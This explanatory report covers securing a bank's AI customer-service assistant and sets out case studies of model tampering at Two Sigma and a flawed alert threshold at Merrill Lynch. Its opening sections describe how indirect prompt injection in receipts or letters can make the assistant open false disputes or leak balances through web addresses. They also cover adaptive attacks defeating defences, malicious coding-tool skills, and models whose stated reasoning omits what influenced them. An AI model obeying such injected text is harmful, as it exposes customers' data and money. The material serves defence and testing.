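Even with perfect access rights, a customer's own file could contain a prompt injection, because other people wrote some of the text in it. Merchants send letters about disputed payments, for example, and customers upload receipts as evidence.

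A language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text. Developers can label each part, and suppliers train their models to prioritise the operator's instructions, but neither measure guarantees that a model will treat each part as labelled. A passage worded as an instruction can therefore change what the model does. The user types the hostile text in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection it arrives in a document, email or web page, and the customer may notice nothing unusual.

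Databases have a similar weakness when programmers are careless. An attacker can type a database command into a web form, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the customer's input, so that the database always treats the input as data. Today's language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

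Filters check text before it reaches the model and the answer afterwards. Simple filters look for known phrases, and more capable ones use a second language model as a judge. But an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways and can also try to fool the judge. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker tries 300 wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent.

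In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences under this kind of pressure. The defences, which included special prompts, extra training and filter models, were designed to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and other methods, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Few fraudsters have as much computing power or know as much about a bank's defences, so these results are closer to a worst case than to what a bank would normally face.

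Models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported that about 5% of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When the attacker had ten attempts, the success rate rose to about a third. Newer models may resist better, but a bank would need a rate very close to zero before it could let a model move money with no safeguard other than its training.

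### Limiting what the assistant can do

A bank should assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes, and should make sure this causes little harm. The most effective control is to give the assistant very few powers. FINOS recommends that customer-service agents have read-only access to accounts and no ability to make transfers. Opening a dispute is an exception to the read-only rule, so the bank has to design the tool for it carefully.

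The dispute tool in this example accepts only a payment from the customer's own account and a reason from a fixed list. It has no field for an amount or a payee. Refunds go back to the account that made the payment, and the tool manager rejects a third dispute from the same customer on the same day. If an injection takes over the model completely, the attacker can open two false disputes, which staff can withdraw.

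The assistant also must have no way to send data out. It can't send email or browse the web, and the app doesn't load images or links from the model's answers. Otherwise, an injection could make the model write a web address containing the customer's balance, and the app would send the balance to the attacker's server when it loaded the address.

The approval gate in version 3 shows the customer the date, merchant and amount from the bank's own records before a dispute goes ahead. The dispute proceeds only if the customer presses a button to approve it, and the approval applies only to those exact details. FINOS considers confirmation by the requester the weakest form of approval and suitable only for low-impact actions, so the bank might have a member of staff approve disputes above £500.

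Computer failures can also cause duplicate disputes. If the connection drops just after the assistant opens a dispute, the software may try again and open a second one. The bank can give each request a unique reference and have the disputes system ignore repeats. If the outcome remains unclear, a person should check it before anyone tries again.

Testers need to attack these limits directly. They can send the tool manager another customer's payment, change the details after approval, submit the same approval twice and look for another route into the disputes system. They don't need to fool the model first, because the limits should hold whatever the model writes.

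*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further, describing CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the part that makes decisions. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another reads documents but cannot use tools. Software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before every action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The guarantees cover only what the system does with data and tools, so malicious text in a receipt could still cause a wrong answer.

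### Passwords and keys

The tool manager needs a key to use the disputes system, and the model should never see that key. Attackers can often get a model to reveal its instructions, so they could also get a key stored in the prompt. FINOS recommends keeping keys in a separate vault and issuing temporary ones that work for a single task. The tool manager adds the key after the model has made its request.

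Keys also get into logs, because many programs record failed requests in full. Developers can configure the logging software to remove the keys. To test this, they can use a recognisable fake key, make requests fail in various ways, and search the prompts, answers, error messages and logs for it.

### Code review and AI-written code

The search filter and the tool manager are ordinary programs, and a bug in either could undo the protections above. A language model may have written some of their code.

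Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested more than 100 language models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. It gave them 80 programming tasks in four languages. Each task could be completed either securely or with a well-known type of security flaw, and the models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked better but was not noticeably more secure. Veracode deliberately chose tasks that made mistakes likely, so the 45% figure does not apply to AI-written code in general.

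*BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on writing complete server programs. The researchers gave the models 392 tasks, checked whether each program worked and then tried to break into it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked. Rates may differ for the newer models firms now use, but a successful demonstration is poor evidence that a program is secure.

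Automatic scanners catch some of these flaws but can miss errors that depend on the bank's own rules. Suppose a coding tool writes a search filter that takes the customer number from the web request instead of the login session. The filter works for honest customers and passes the usual tests, but anyone who edits the number can read another customer's statements. A scanner may miss this error because it does not have the bank's rule that the number must come from the login session. The bank therefore needs a second programmer who knows the rule to review every change to the filter or the tool manager, whether a person or a coding tool wrote it.

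FINOS's *governance as code* describes a pipeline that checks required controls every time developers build a new version. It warns that human oversight often exists in policy documents but not in the running system. A bank can test its own pipeline by submitting a change with a deliberate flaw and seeing whether anything stops it.

AI coding tools also recommend software packages that do not exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended were invented. An attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. The bank can prevent this by allowing only approved packages in fixed versions.

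Genuine packages have flaws too, and large banks are backing a shared effort to fix open-source software, according to FINOS's *Major Banks Back OSERA to Deliver Industry Wide Remediation Standards and Fixes* (2026). Attackers can also compromise a component at its supplier, as in the intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face.

Version 3 of the framework adds the risk from "skills", which are add-ons for AI coding tools. A skill usually combines written instructions for the model with small programs that run on the developer's computer. A malicious skill can therefore both mislead the coding tool and steal passwords directly. Some attackers hide instructions in characters that the model processes but that are invisible on screen.

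FINOS recommends that a central team review each skill and keep approved copies in the bank's own store. The coding tool can then reject any copy that has changed since the review and run the skill's programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to passwords. Scanners help with the workload but need tuning. On its own benchmark, Cisco cut warnings from its skill scanner by 77%, and the scanner still caught every malicious skill.

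### Adversarial testing before release

Because the assistant's wording varies, testers can't compare its output with a single reference answer. FINOS suggests building a store of documents with known facts and checking whether each answer contains the right facts. A bank might accept 480 correct answers to 500 questions about payments, but it should not accept any answer that contains another customer's data.

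An assistant can pass such a test and still leak data. If 1% of its answers leaked data, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of its answers to 300 random questions did, by the same arithmetic as in the filter example. Random questions also show little about how the assistant would respond to someone looking for a weakness.

The bank therefore needs testers who did not build the system and who behave like attackers. They should know how its defences work, because attackers may find out. The testers can hide instructions in receipts and merchants' letters, spread an attack over several messages and adjust it whenever it fails. Each successful attack becomes a permanent test for later versions. The testers should also record how much damage each successful injection could do. If they control the model's text but can only open two disputes, the bank may be able to release the assistant.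 If they reach another customer's statement, the bank has to repair the search filter before release.

### Signed versions

The bank must release the same system it tested. The assistant's behaviour depends on its code, instructions, search settings, list of tools and filter thresholds. Someone who can change any of these in the live system can bypass every test. An employee at the hedge fund Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to live trading models.

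The bank can put all these parts into one package and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if any part changes. An approver signs the hash with a private key, and the live system rejects any package whose signature doesn't match. Testers can check this by changing one word in the instructions and trying to start the assistant.

A signature can't cover a model that runs on the supplier's computers. FINOS recommends requesting a fixed version of the model, testing each new version before switching to it and keeping the old one available for rollback. The contract should require notice of changes. Suppliers can still change something without telling customers, so the bank might ask the assistant the same 200 test questions every night and look for a sudden change in the results. The bank also has to find out when the supplier will retire the old version, because it can't roll back after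 that.

### Logs fit for investigation

If a customer complains that she never opened a dispute, an investigator needs to know which version of the assistant was running, which documents it retrieved, what the filters returned, what request the model sent to the tool manager and whether the customer pressed the button. If the log shows a request right after the assistant processed an uploaded receipt, and no button press, the investigator should check the receipt for an injection and the approval gate for a bug.

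FINOS describes four levels of logging. The first keeps almost no records and suits low-risk tools under close human supervision. The second records enough to reproduce events, the third adds the model's written reasons, and the fourth adds full context and protection against tampering. FINOS recommends recording reasons for customer-facing decisions, a recommendation that would apply to this assistant.

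Investigators should not rely heavily on those reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models questions with hints to the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average. A record of which documents and tools the assistant used is better evidence than its own explanation.

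To limit the privacy risk, the bank can keep the record of events for years, but encrypt the full conversations and store them separately for a shorter time. Few people should have access to both.

Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry to make tampering visible. If rᵢ is the new record and hᵢ₋₁ the previous hash, the new hash is hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). Changing an old record changes every later hash. An insider could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to a system the insider does not control. The bank can test the whole log by giving an investigator an invented complaint and seeing whether they can work out what happened without the developers' help.

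### NIST and the UK–US guidelines

Two sets of voluntary government guidance cover many of the same topics. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends its general advice on secure software to AI. The NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), which agencies from 18 countries endorsed.

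| Control in the assistant | NIST practices | UK–US guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Masked data and separate test systems | Protect data and separate development environments | Track and protect data and other assets |
| Retrieval that follows access rights | No specific practice | Control access to models and data |
| Narrow tool permissions | Design software to reduce security risks | Restrict the actions an AI component can trigger |
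| Code review and scanning | Review code and check reused components | Secure the supply chain |
| Adversarial testing | Test the running software for weaknesses | Evaluate security before release |
| Signed versions | Let users verify a release, and archive it | Use hashes or signatures to protect the model |
| Logs | Log and check inputs and outputs | Monitor the system's behaviour and inputs |

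The NIST document leaves out the operation of AI systems after release, so it is less useful for retrieval and live permissions. The UK–US guidelines cover operation, but only in general terms. A bank that follows the FINOS controls will have evidence that it meets most of the recommendations in both documents. This bank should also check the recommendations for firms that train their own models, even though it does not train its own.

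### The cost in speed and usefulness

Filters cause the most obvious delay. Many assistants display an answer as the model writes it, so the customer might see the first words after half a second. A filter that checks the complete answer has to wait until the model finishes. If writing takes four seconds and checking takes one, the customer sees nothing for five seconds. FINOS suggests showing the text immediately and withdrawing it if the filter finds a problem, but the customer may already have read it.

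Filters also block honest people. Suppose the assistant receives 20,000 questions a day, ten of which are attacks. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of ordinary questions will block about 200 ordinary questions a day, so only about one blocked question in 23 will be an attack. A customer's question about a fraudulent email may be especially likely to be blocked, because it can quote the text the filter is looking for.

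Removing data makes some answers worse. If the bank strips merchants' names from statements, the assistant can no longer explain the £38 payment. Narrow permissions mean customers still have to phone the bank for many tasks, and the written reasons in the logs make every answer cost more. Reviews also slow developers down. FINOS proposes reviewing updates to critical skills within 48 hours, which is a long wait for a developer who needs a fix.

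The fixed limits on disputes add almost no delay, because the tool manager can check them in a few milliseconds. If the assistant is too slow, the bank can stop using the judge model for questions about branch opening hours, whose answers use no customer data, and keep every limit on what the assistant can do.

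## Two Sigma: unauthorised changes to live trading models

Signing a release protects a model only if the signature covers every setting that affects its output. At Two Sigma, a New York fund manager that relies heavily on computer models, many employees could change the settings of models already being used to invest clients' money. According to US authorities, one employee did so secretly for almost two years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm on 16 January 2025.

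### The models and their settings

Two Sigma's modelers used past data to build models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments. The firm used these forecasts to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. Each model had parameters, which are numbers that control how it behaves, such as how strongly it reacts to a recent price rise.

Two Sigma kept the parameters of some models in a database. According to ThinkAdvisor's (2025) account of the SEC's findings, staff warned that many employees had unrestricted access to it. An employee could therefore change what an approved model did without touching its code, and a code review would not have detected the change.

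Employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in the models could hurt clients' returns, but Two Sigma did not fix them until about four and a half years later. The SEC's order dates the fix to October 2023, although its press release gives August 2023.

### What the employee allegedly changed

In December 2023, Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma, identified himself in a court filing as the employee involved. He denied responsibility for the losses. Most of the public detail about his conduct comes from charges that US authorities brought in September 2025 and have not proved in court.

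Between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu manipulated at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). He allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

In the criminal case, prosecutors allege that Wu tested the models on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform once released, and that he changed their parameters after the firm had approved and released them (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, 2025).

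A copied forecast can do harm even if the original is good. Suppose a fund averages the forecasts of three models, which forecast that a share will return 3%, −1% and 1%. The average is 1%. If the third model copies the first without the fund's knowledge, the average rises to about 1.7%. If the fund buys $10 million of the share for each percentage point of forecast return, it will then buy about $17 million, although it has no new information.

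The average also becomes less reliable. If the three models make independent errors of the same typical size *s*, the typical error of their average is *s*/√3, or about 0.58*s*. If one model copies another, the fund still appears to have three independent forecasts but has only two, one of which counts double, and the typical error of the average rises to √5*s*/3, or about 0.75*s*.

The copying could still benefit the modeler, because a copy of a successful forecast also looks successful. Wu said in his filing that he had earned $2.8 million in 2021, and prosecutors put his inflated pay for 2022 at about $23 million. When one researcher's pay rises eightfold, the firm has good reason to have someone else check the models behind it before paying.

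### Discovery, gains and losses

Prosecutors say that Two Sigma itself uncovered the scheme, and that Wu then made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm suspended him in August 2023, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). The newspaper links his downfall to a viral anonymous social media post from January 2023 that boasted of a quant's pay. It gives no evidence that the post led the firm to discover the altered models, and the suspension came seven months after the post.

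In October 2023, Two Sigma told investors that an employee's manipulation of its models had cost clients about $170 million. Other funds made about $450 million in unintended gains, and West Side Spirit reports that these included funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest. The gains exceeded the losses by about $280 million, so a manager looking only at total profit would have seen no sign of a problem.

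The SEC put the harm to clients at at least $165 million. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation, and agreed to pay a combined $90 million in civil penalties. The firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

### The duty Two Sigma breached

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a fund manager has a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty in its clients' interest. The SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma breached this duty by failing to reasonably address weaknesses it knew about. It also found that the firm had failed to adopt adequate written policies and to supervise the employee properly.

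Negligence is enough for this type of breach, so the SEC did not have to show that Two Sigma meant to harm anyone. The firm also could not offset one client's loss with another's gain, because it owed the duty to each of them. Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of SEC enforcement, said an adviser must fix serious weaknesses of this kind "promptly and fully", according to Investment Executive.

This is stricter than the 2026 guidance on models for US banks, which is not binding. The SEC relied on a general duty that already applied to every investment adviser, so it needed no special rule about models or AI.

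Two Sigma also violated whistleblower protections by requiring departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Such a requirement can discourage the people most likely to know about an unfixed weakness from reporting it.

### The cases against Wu

On 11 September 2025, prosecutors announced an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive and are seeking forfeiture of his Manhattan apartment. The SEC sued him the same day. It asked the court to order him to give up his gains with interest and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working for investment advisers. News reports up to late 2026 mention neither an arrest nor a judgment in these cases.

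Earlier, in December 2023, Wu had filed his own petition asking a court to make Two Sigma name the employees who had talked to investors and journalists about him, so that he could sue them for defamation. In it, he blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The case ended in 2024.

In its case against Two Sigma, the SEC also found serious weaknesses in the firm's controls, which supports part of this defence. But weak controls do not rule out fraud. If researchers did routinely change live models, that might help explain why nobody noticed these changes sooner, but not why anyone would tell the firm that copied forecasts were unique.

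Wu also linked the weak controls to a feud between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. In March 2023, the firm disclosed that the feud was affecting employees' ability to do key research and engineering work. The feud could have delayed a repair, but staff had recognised the weakness four years before the disclosure. The founders are still in dispute, and the firm is considering selling a minority stake to an outside investor who could break deadlocks, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute*.

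### Deadlines for known weaknesses

Two Sigma's first opportunity to prevent the alleged changes came in 2019. If the firm had set a 90-day deadline that March and met it, it would have closed the database by the end of June, 29 months before the first alleged change.

A useful deadline needs a named owner and a consequence for missing it. For example, the firm might give the head of engineering 30 days to start monitoring the database and 90 days to restrict access to it. If the head of engineering misses either deadline, the matter goes automatically to a senior executive, who must either fund the repair or accept the risk in writing. That acceptance should expire after a few months so that the weakness doesn't stay open indefinitely.

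The deadline should reflect the damage someone could do, even if nobody has done any yet. A database that many people can edit may cause no trouble for years, which makes the repair easy to postpone. Two Sigma probably needed a deadline more than any other control discussed here, because its staff had already found the problem.

### Separating writers from releasers

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. In a trading firm, modelers write and test models, and a release team puts them into the live system. Modelers can read the live settings but not change them. With this control in place, the first alleged change, in November 2021, would have failed with an error message.

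The separation has to cover every route to the settings. Modelers who lose access to the database but know the password of a program that can write to it can still change the settings. A tester can check for such gaps by logging in as an ordinary modeler and trying to alter a harmless live setting by every available route.

Testing needs the same separation, because restricting the live database would not have stopped a modeler from using misleading test data before release. To prevent that, the independent validator should choose the test data as well as run the test. Someone other than the modeler should also supply the figures that determine bonuses.

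Removing write access does not stop an insider from copying models, so firms also have to limit who can read them. In January 2025, prosecutors indicted a former trader at another quantitative firm, Headlands Technologies, for allegedly stealing its source code.

### Two-person approval

Separation moves the power to change live models from the modelers to the release team, and someone on that team could also misuse it. With two-person approval, a second person must approve each change before the database accepts it. Like separation, this control would have applied to the first change at Two Sigma in November 2021, when the second person could have asked what the change was for.

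The second person needs to see how a change affects the model's forecasts, because a parameter that moves from 0.8 to 0.1 means little to anyone who did not build the model. Software can run the old and new versions on the last 60 trading days and show how their forecasts differ. It can also show how closely the new forecasts match those of every other live model. If the correlation with a colleague's model jumps from 0.2 to 0.95, where 1 means the two move in perfect step, the reviewer can ask why.

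The database itself has to reject any change that lacks a second approval, including changes by its administrators. Two people can still collude, and a reviewer of model changes can become inattentive.

### Versioned and signed settings

A versioned database never overwrites a setting. It records each change as a new entry with the date, the reason and the person who made it. The firm can then sign each approved version, including its parameters, just as a bank signs the versions of its AI assistant.

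The trading system can verify the signature whenever it loads a model. With this check in place in November 2021, the system would have refused to load a model if someone had got past the access rules and changed a parameter. The firm would also need to decide in advance what the system does after a refusal, such as loading the last approved version. Modelers must not have access to the signing key, or they could sign their own changes.

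Versioning would also have helped in August 2023, when Wu allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. In a history that nobody could edit, those changes would have appeared as new entries and left the old ones in place. The firm could then have rerun the approved version for each day, compared the resulting trades with the real ones and calculated what each client had gained or lost.

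### Comparing live settings with approved ones

An automatic comparison catches changes that the other controls miss. For example, a separate program could compare the settings of each live model with the approved copy every 15 minutes and alert someone outside the research team if they differ. This would have raised an alert within 15 minutes of the first alleged change, which the firm took 21 months to learn of.

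The program should read the values the trading system is using. If it reads only the database, an insider could change a value, wait for the system to load it and restore the original before the next comparison. The approved copy must be stored where modelers cannot alter it.

Some settings change legitimately. A model may recalculate its parameters every night from new prices, so comparing them with fixed values would raise a false alarm every morning. For these models, the firm can approve the calculation method and a permitted range for the result. A second computer can repeat the calculation from the same prices and check that the results match, apart from rounding differences.

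This comparison is also a good temporary measure. Reorganising access to a large database can take months, because many programs may depend on it, but a small team could probably build a basic comparison in weeks. Two Sigma could have started using one in 2019 while it worked on a full repair. Monitoring the models' results would add a further check, but results can look good for a long time after someone has tampered with a model.

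### Keeping research fast

Researchers have a reasonable objection to reviewing every model change. Their work consists largely of changing numbers to see what happens, and they discard most of their attempts. If a modeler tried 200 versions of a model in a week and put one into use, reviewing each version for half an hour would take colleagues 100 hours.

The firm can avoid most of this delay by applying the controls only to live systems. Modelers can freely change copies of the models that have no connection for placing orders or changing live settings. Only the version they want to use with clients' money needs approval, which takes half an hour instead of 100 hours. A small trial with real money counts as live, because clients can lose money in it.

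Approval still takes time. Markets can move while a good change waits, and a data fault may need attention within minutes. The firm can let one person make an emergency change if a second person reviews it within the hour and the change expires at the end of the day. The automatic comparison should still report the change, so that nobody can use the emergency route unnoticed.

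## Merrill Lynch: a risk-score threshold that hid suspicious transactions

Tests by Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage business, showed that a risk-score cut-off was keeping suspicious activity away from investigators, but the firm left it in place for more than three years. The SEC fined Merrill $7.5 million on 29 June 2026. The problem was the reverse of the one at Two Sigma, where an employee allegedly changed settings that should have stayed as the firm had approved them.

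### How the scoring worked

US banks and brokers must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transactions have no lawful purpose. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and provide leads for law enforcement.

Merrill relied on Bank of America software called Event Processor to find such transactions. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), automated monitors and employees raised alerts about possibly suspicious events. The software combined related alerts into an "Event Group" and gave each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more became cases for investigators, and nobody investigated the rest.

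A group's score could rise if the software detected more related events. But if a group had not become a case after 13 months, its oldest events "retired" and the newer ones formed a new group. This could hide a slow pattern. For example, if points simply added up and a customer made one 9-point transfer every seven months, the second transfer would bring the score to 18, but the first would retire before the third arrived. The score would never reach 20, so nobody would look at the account.

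The cut-off was a fixed rule, but the SEC does not explain how Event Processor calculated its scores, so the public record does not show whether the scoring used machine learning or fixed rules.

The SEC also does not say who chose 20 points, or why. The software belonged to Bank of America, but Merrill kept the legal duty to file its own reports. Saving money is a plausible motive. The OCC found in its *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds and had not put enough resources into investigations. Maynard Nexsen's *FinCEN Issues Substantial Money Penalty* describes an earlier case in which a different bank capped the output of its monitoring software instead of adding capacity, despite staff warnings, and failed to file more than 2,000 reports. The SEC made no comparable finding about Merrill's motives.

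### What Merrill knew and what it did

Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below 20 points and estimated what share would lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) if investigated, which they called the SAR yield. From at least April 2020, the samples showed high yields for certain groups below the cut-off. Some of these yields were higher than those of groups that had passed it, so the score was ranking some groups in the wrong order, and moving the cut-off could only partly correct that.

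The companies lowered the cut-off in December 2023, 44 months after the earliest warning for which the SEC gives a date. They also reviewed groups that had fallen below the old one, and Merrill filed many late reports. Bank of America hired a consultant to assess its whole anti-money-laundering program.

The SEC gives no count of the unreviewed groups or the missing reports, but it says the suspicious activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Examples included large transfers in round amounts, cash transactions that customers appeared to have split up to avoid reporting rules, and activity by people named in earlier reports. A rule sending any group that involved a previously reported customer to an investigator, whatever its score, could have caught the last kind.

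Merrill settled without admitting the findings. It had settled two earlier SEC cases over missing reports, in 2017 and 2023. In the second, the SEC (2023) found that Merrill's parent company had used a $25,000 reporting threshold for a decade when the rule required $5,000. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, counted nearly 1,500 missing reports. Comparing the setting with the regulation would have revealed the threshold error. No regulation specifies the right risk score, so a firm can only check a cut-off of 20 by investigating groups on both sides of it.

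In October 2026, FinCEN imposed a much larger penalty on the bank itself: $1.2 billion, including $750 million assessed by the OCC. The bank had reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). It admitted wilful violations, which FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) defines to include reckless disregard. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the OCC found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and that it was still failing to do so more than a year after the 2024 order. The bank said it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in its repairs.

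### Silent failure

A silent failure occurs when a system runs normally but misses what it is meant to detect. Event Processor kept producing scores and cases, so investigators still had work to do, and no error message appeared.

The usual performance figures can improve during a silent failure. If investigators open 1,000 cases a month and 300 lead to reports, the yield is 30%. Raising the cut-off might reduce this to 500 cases and 200 reports. The yield rises to 40% and the workload halves, but the bank files 100 fewer reports a month. A manager who sees only the yield and the workload would think the change had worked.

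Some transactions never receive a score. The law firm Troutman describes a broker-dealer that left more than 50,000 foreign currency wires, worth over $10 billion, outside its automated monitoring. FinCEN fined the firm $125 million. A daily comparison of the number of wires the firm sent with the number its monitoring system received would have revealed this gap, which no study of scores would have shown.

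### Outcome checks

An outcome check compares what the system flagged with what people later learned from other sources, which for a bank include police inquiries, warnings from other banks and customers' fraud complaints. Treasury investigators found that Bank of America relied heavily on such outside information, instead of its own systems, to identify suspicious activity, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*.

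A bank can also use each outside warning to test its monitoring. If the police ask about a customer, the bank can check what its software recorded about that customer the week before. A score of 17 means the software detected the activity but the cut-off excluded it. If the software had raised no alert, the bank needs a new detection rule, because lowering the cut-off would not help.

Out of 200 such inquiries, a bank might find that 50 customers already had a case, 110 had a group below the cut-off and 40 had no alert. That would be strong evidence against the cut-off. But outside warnings arrive late and cover only activity that someone else noticed.

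### Drift measures

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or the scores it produces. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share in an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (*c* − *p*) × ln(*c*/*p*)

Here *c* is a band's current share, *p* is its past share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all bands. No band can reduce the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. If no band's share has changed, the index is zero.

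In this invented example, a bank compares this year's scores with those from the year when it last tested its cut-off of 20.

| Score band | Past share | Current share | Difference | ln(*c*/*p*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.0182 |
| 10–19 | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 | +0.336 | 0.0404 |
| 20 or more | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.0045 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.0631 |

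By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 indicates a large change, so the bank would take no action at 0.063. But if it has 100,000 groups a year, the number just below the cut-off has risen from 30,000 to 42,000, while the number of cases has fallen from 10,000 to 8,000. A bank should set a separate alarm for the band just below its cut-off.

If the bank compares each month only with the month before, a slow change may never set off the alarm, because every step is small. Comparing each month with the same past period avoids this.

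More fundamentally, drift measures cannot detect a cut-off that was wrong from the start. If Merrill's scores had kept the same distribution from 2020 to 2023, the index would have stayed at zero even as Merrill failed to file the reports.

### Sampling below the cut-off

The most direct check is to investigate a random sample of the alerts the system discards. Merrill and its parent did this, and it worked.

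How much a reassuring result shows depends on the sample size. Suppose investigators examine 300 discarded alerts and find nothing suspicious. As with the 300 random questions for the bank's AI assistant, a true rate of 1% would still give this result about 5% of the time. The sample therefore cannot comfortably rule out any rate up to about 1%, which would be 1,000 suspicious alerts among 100,000 unreviewed ones.

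The bank can quickly estimate this limit by dividing three by the sample size. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% requires a clean sample of about 3,000 alerts, and even then up to 100 in every 100,000 alerts could be suspicious. At two hours per alert, reviewing 3,000 alerts takes 6,000 hours, compared with 600 hours for 300.

If 15 of the 300 alerts are suspicious, the best estimate of the overall rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. For 100,000 alerts, that is 3,000 to 8,000 missed reports, and even 3,000 is reason enough to act.

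An overall sample can also miss a problem concentrated in one type of alert. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 alerts concern transfers to one high-risk country, and 40% of these are suspicious but none of the other alerts are. A random sample of 300 alerts would include about six of these transfers, of which two or three would be suspicious, so the problem would look minor. A separate sample of 50 such transfers would include about 20 suspicious ones. The bank should sample each score band and each main type of alert separately.

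Investigators should not know which alerts come from below the cut-off, or they may assume that a low score means the customer is innocent. The bank can mix the sampled alerts into their ordinary cases. It also has to take the sample before old events retire.

### From a bad result to an incident

Merrill's sampling produced warnings for years without prompting a change. A firm can avoid this by deciding in advance which results count as an incident. For example, it might declare one whenever the yield in any band below the cut-off is more than half the yield in the band just above it. If the cut-off were 20 points, yields of 12% at 15–19 points and 15% at 20–24 points would require the firm to act without waiting for the next quarterly meeting.

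The analyst who finds the breach should tell the owner of the monitoring system and the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance the same day. Independent risk staff, who check the system under the bank's model risk management, also need to know, as do the firm's lawyers and every subsidiary that relies on the software, because each subsidiary may have its own duty to report. The OCC ordered Bank of America to give its board timely written reports on any failure of data, models, rules or thresholds that let potentially suspicious activity escape review. These reports must also cover the repair and the tests showing that it works.

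A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts that may justify one. For a suspicious alert in the sample, that happens when an investigator reads the file. It is harder to say when it happens for the thousands of similar alerts outside the sample, since nobody has looked at them. The SEC concluded from the sampling results that Merrill at least had reason to suspect that certain groups of alerts below 20 points would lead to reports. On this view, a firm cannot ignore a reliable estimate just because it has not yet identified the individual customers.

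This reasoning could discourage firms from sampling, because a firm that doesn't test its cut-off collects no evidence against itself. But avoiding the test offers limited protection, because banks must have their anti-money-laundering programs independently tested and FinCEN counts wilful blindness as a wilful violation.

To contain the problem, the bank should keep the monitoring running and send more alerts to people. A firm has to stop a runaway trading program, but switching off the monitoring would leave the bank with even fewer alerts. Within days, the bank can lower the cut-off for the bands or alert types with high yields. Choosing a permanent cut-off takes longer, because analysts need to try several on past data and estimate how many cases each would create. Someone outside the monitoring team should approve the change, and the bank should repeat the sampling just below the new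 cut-off a month later.

### Re-examining past cases

A new cut-off only affects future alerts, so the bank also has to review the alerts that the old one discarded. It should first suspend all deletion of old alerts and transaction records. The review should go back to when the bank introduced the old cut-off, unless evidence shows that it worked well for a time.

The bank can then apply the new cut-off to the old groups and investigate those that pass. It should start with accounts that are still open, because suspicious money may still be moving through them. Investigators should review each customer's whole history, including events that had retired separately, and record why whenever they decide not to file a report.

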